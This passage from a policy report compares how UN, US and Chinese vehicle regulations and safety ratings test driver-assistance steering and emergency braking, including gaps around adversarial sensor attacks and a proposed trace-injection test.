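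Regulation 171 requires the carmaker to explain how the system works, what its limits are and how it handles failures. The authority audits that explanation and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The carmaker also has to monitor the system after sale. This approach suits interactions between functions better than a single pass-or-fail test because an auditor can ask what emergency braking does when the lane estimate is wrong, though the result depends on whether the auditor raises such questions.

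The regulation also addresses one interaction directly, by prohibiting an active Level 2 system from switching off or suppressing emergency braking that is already on. This would rule out a design like Uber's, which disabled the factory emergency braking. But a compliant car could still gain little protection if its emergency braking received the same false distance as its cruise control, as in the simulations by Chen and colleagues.

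Driver monitoring is stricter than under Regulation 79, since the system has to warn a driver who has looked away for about five seconds. That is still twice the 2.5-second reaction time that researchers assume. Only inattention triggers the warning, so an attentive driver would get no warning from it if the system misread the lane.

Governments are still changing the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists an amendment that all 39 countries present approved in November 2024. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft of further amendments, the 02 series. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but was concerned that longer hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. A driver whose hands are off the wheel also needs longer to correct a sudden swerve caused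 by an attack.

Another proposal, for the existing 01 series, would revise how systems behave at their boundaries and when they may withhold a request to put hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs notes that it introduces the term "highway-like road", and reports that at a later session China's expert called a concept in the amendments incompatible with his country's road classification. He was apparently referring to "highway-like road".

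### When the car may suppress emergency braking

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking for a car or pedestrian ahead. According to the 2020 text on MarkLines, it concentrates on urban driving. It requires the system to work at least from 10 to 60 km/h. Test cars approach a stationary target and one moving at 20 km/h. A car travelling at 40 km/h must avoid the stationary target, but the original text allows a car travelling at 60 km/h to hit it at up to 35 km/h.

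The driver can override the brakes during an intervention and may also be able to turn the function off beforehand. Regulation 152 requires at least two deliberate actions to turn it off, and the function must come back on when the driver restarts the car. An amendment in force since 30 September 2021 added rules for automatic deactivation and improved the assessment of false reactions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*.

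On some cars, turning off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, also automatically deactivates emergency braking. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) would require two deliberate actions in this case too, so that one button press doesn't turn off both functions.

The American rule, FMVSS 127, is stricter about switches that disable emergency braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* prohibits carmakers from providing a control that puts emergency braking into a mode that no longer meets the standard, except in law-enforcement vehicles. Once compliance becomes mandatory, new cars could not have the setting that lets Ford drivers use BlueCruise without emergency braking.

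However, the standard also lets carmakers deactivate emergency braking in low-range four-wheel drive, in tow mode, or when "another vehicle system" that is on would have a "negative ancillary impact" on it. The definitions don't specify which systems qualify. A carmaker might argue that this exception covers a Level 2 system that interferes with emergency braking. That reading would defeat much of the standard's purpose, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it. Regulation 171, by contrast, forbids the Level 2 system from suppressing emergency braking that is on.

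### What FMVSS 127 tests

FMVSS 127 applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Emergency braking for a vehicle ahead has to work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 to 90 mph), and for a pedestrian up to 73 km/h (45 mph). The tests cover a smaller range:

| Lead vehicle | Speed of the tested car | Does a driver brake too? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10 to 80 km/h | No |
| Stopped | 70 to 100 km/h | Yes |
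| Moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | No |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h | Yes |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g from 50 or 80 km/h | The same, 12 to 40 m behind | Tested both ways |

In tests where the driver brakes, braking begins about one second after the collision warning. The car must avoid any contact in every test. NHTSA can choose any value within the test ranges, so a carmaker can't tune the system to a few known speeds.

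For the stopped and slower-moving vehicles, each test begins at a time to collision of five seconds:

L₀ = 5 × (v_car − v_lead)

When a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 80 km/h, L₀ is 111 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² takes about 31 metres, which leaves the system about 80 metres to recognise the obstacle. The tests with a braking lead vehicle can leave less margin, since a 12-metre gap at 80 km/h is a headway of only 0.54 seconds.

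The standard also tests for needless braking. The car must drive over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and between two parked vehicles, without braking hard. Otherwise, a carmaker could easily pass the collision tests by making emergency braking react to everything.

The San Antonio crash happened in conditions that the standard's tests don't cover. The Ford hit a stationary car at 74.7 mph (about 120 km/h), which is within the required operating range but 20 km/h above the fastest test. It also happened at night, and the lead-vehicle tests take place in daylight. The standard's lighting conditions cover only daylight of at least 2,000 lux and darkness of at most 0.2 lux, while road lighting commonly produces about 10 to 20 lux. Read literally, the requirement to work "under the conditions specified" doesn't extend to a well-lit highway at night.

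FMVSS 127 does not specify how automatic emergency braking must measure distance. A system with its own radar and one that shares a camera with lane centering can both pass, because the tests do not deceive any sensor. The standard requires the car to detect malfunctions, including poor performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and alert the driver. An adversarial patch on the road does not obstruct the sensor, so a system could comply without detecting the patch.

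The tests allow any adaptive cruise control setting and don't require a collision warning while cruise control is on. These provisions cover one pair of functions, but they don't require the car to steer itself during the test.

### The dispute over the American deadline

NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. It made small changes that November after carmakers petitioned. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) describes the changes as clarifying the warning signals, correcting one pedestrian test and removing superfluous language.

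The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The case was still pending in late November 2026, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The alliance calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology and objects most to the requirement to avoid every collision at up to 62 mph.

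On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the small-manufacturer deadline from 2030 to 2032. The proposal is open for 60 days of public comment, so the 2029 deadline still applies. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also wants data on false braking.

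NHTSA feared that some vehicles might fail to qualify for sale without a delay to the automatic emergency braking requirement, according to its notice as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a reply from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found it odd that the same government department was speeding up approval of automated vehicles that also depend on automatic braking.

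Both sides have a point. NHTSA's test results suggest that many current systems would fail, but a delay leaves those weaker systems on sale for longer. Nearly all new American cars already have some form of emergency braking because 20 carmakers voluntarily promised it in 2016, but that promise didn't set a standard for how well the braking had to work at highway speed.

### How the cybersecurity regulation treats sensors

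UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, which an authority certifies for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the carmaker must also assess the risks, reduce them and test whether its measures work. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States doesn't apply it.

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that the carmaker must consider. Most concern computers and communications, such as false messages or malicious software updates, but three entries mention sensors:

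- replacing an authorised sensor with an unauthorised one;
- interfering with short-range wireless systems or sensors;
- manipulating the information that a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a sensor in the gearbox.

The magnet is the most useful precedent for a deceived camera. In both cases, an intact sensor accurately records something that somebody has altered, whether a magnetic field or the road. A carmaker would therefore find it hard to argue that cybersecurity covers only intrusions into the car's electronics, which was one possible reading of ISO/SAE 21434.

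The annex is less helpful about the remedy for this group of threats, which it suggests is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. That makes sense for a gearbox, which an attacker has to reach, but nobody can control access to a public road in the same way. If a listed measure isn't enough, Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to find another suitable one. An authority could therefore ask for a cross-check between sensors, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test, a type of attack or an acceptable success rate. Two carmakers might give the same threat very different amounts of attention and both be approved.

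### What crash reports can reveal

In the United States, NHTSA also collects crash reports under an order it first issued in 2021. As amended in June 2025, the order requires companies to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and either somebody died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflated. Companies must report within five days of learning of the crash.

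These reports can reveal a pattern, such as repeated crashes into stationary vehicles. They are a poor measure of how common a failure is, because they don't include the distance driven without a crash, and because carmakers whose cars automatically transmit data learn about more crashes than other carmakers do. They also omit incidents in which a car crosses a lane line but hits nothing.

A successful attack might appear in such a report as an unexplained lane departure. Investigators would need the camera images and the network's outputs to identify the cause, but cars don't always store them, as investigators of the San Antonio crash found.

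China's new standard includes rules on data recording, which could help with this problem if they cover the right data.

### China's mandatory standards

China's mandatory national standard GB 47955-2026 applies to "combined driving assistance", the Chinese term for systems that control steering and speed at the same time. Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements* reports that the draft was complete on 15 April 2026 and set common rules for safety design, testing and type approval. The government approved the standard around the end of June.

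According to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026), the standard sets requirements for systems that stay in one lane, systems that can use several lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. It covers how they perform and how they communicate with the driver, as well as the carmaker's safety procedures, user instructions and user training. Training, which vehicle standards don't usually include, might have helped the driver in Key Largo, who expected his car to stop for a parked vehicle while his foot was on the accelerator.

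The standard will quickly affect many cars. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have combined assistance, and more than 30% have the navigation-based kind, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

Emergency braking has its own mandatory standard, GB 39901-2025, which replaces a voluntary one from 2021. SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China* dates the new standard's publication to 31 December 2025. The emergency-braking standard takes effect a year after the mandatory standard for combined assistance, which covers steering and following.

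### What the safety ratings add

Ratings can change faster than regulations because a carmaker that scores badly may still sell the car. Since 2026, the European rating organisation Euro NCAP has divided its star rating into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Driver monitoring counts towards safe driving, while emergency braking and lane support count towards crash avoidance.

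Euro NCAP's tests of emergency lane keeping come closest to testing for the hazard of drifting into traffic. In one, a robot steers the car slowly towards the next lane while another vehicle overtakes in that lane, and the car has to steer back before they touch. FMVSS 127 has no test of lateral safety with traffic alongside. But in the Euro NCAP test the robot causes the drift while the car still detects the lane lines correctly, so the test does not cover drift caused by a false line.

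Since 2020, Euro NCAP has graded assisted driving separately. It scores how much the car helps, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and how well it copes in an emergency. The total is the lower of the first two scores plus the third, so a carmaker cannot make up for weak driver supervision with more capable steering. In 2020, a Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for vehicle assistance, 36 for driver engagement, and 95 for safety backup. Its total was therefore 131, which earned the second-lowest grade, "Moderate".

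The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in partial automation systems. It looks at whether the system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate, and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. A good rating also requires that the system won't work while emergency braking or lane departure prevention is switched off. In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems "poor" and none "good".

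IIHS tests emergency braking separately, at 31, 37 and 43 mph, with a target car and a target motorcycle. It also checks whether the car warns of a truck trailer. A system may recognise only the shapes it is tested on, so adding the motorcycle and trailer can expose failures that a standard target car can hide. The fastest test is more than 30 mph below the speed of the San Antonio crash.

### A clean track and a misread lane

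The next table compares the lead-vehicle tests in FMVSS 127 with the earlier example of a car that drifts towards a vehicle alongside.

| | FMVSS 127 lead-vehicle test | Misread lane with traffic alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Lane lines | None, one straight line, or two straight and parallel lines | Real lines and a false or apparently bent one |
| Neighbouring traffic | Nothing within 7.4 m on either side of the car's path | A vehicle 1.47 m away |
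| Path before the warning | Straight, to within 0.3 m | A drift of 0.735 m or more |
| Object ahead | A standard target car, directly ahead | A slower vehicle that the car may be turning away from |
| Surface | Dry, even and with high grip | Possibly worn, patched or wet |
| To pass | Don't touch the target | Stay in the lane and touch nothing |

None of these lead-vehicle tests includes an adversarial patch or altered sensor data. If lane centering made the car swerve beyond the 0.3-metre limit on the path before the collision warning, the run would break the test conditions instead of counting as a failure. That is reasonable for a test of braking, but it excludes the swerve that an attack on steering would cause.

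Regulators use such controlled scenes because a carmaker must be able to repeat a test and get the same result. If the road, target and light changed between runs, it would be unclear whether one car had braked better or had an easier test. American law requires safety standards to be practicable and to use objective terms, because a failed test can lead to a recall.

Critics reply that repeatable tests don't have to be so narrow. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA extend its consumer tests to common obstacles such as crash attenuators and vehicles seen from the side. Those objects can be standardised as easily as a target car. Carmakers, by contrast, complain that even the present test scenes demand too much and will cause erratic braking. Land Line reports that truck drivers have described emergency braking that reacted to the shadow of an overpass, so the worry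 about false reactions has some basis.

An adversarial test would be harder to standardise than an attenuator, because a patch optimised against one network often fails against another, as the sign attacks on production cars showed. If every car faced the same patch, a pass might mean only that the patch suited a different network. Designing a new patch for each car would test its weaknesses more fairly, but it would require access to the carmaker's software, and the result would depend on the testers' skill.

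A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by using trace injection, which tests how the car responds to a perception error instead of staging the attack that would cause it. The regulator could add 15 metres to the distance cruise control receives, or shift the detected lane towards a target vehicle alongside, and check whether the remaining functions prevent a collision. Every car would face an error of the same size. The carmaker would have to provide a secure way to introduce the error and pass it to every function that shares the affected sensor.
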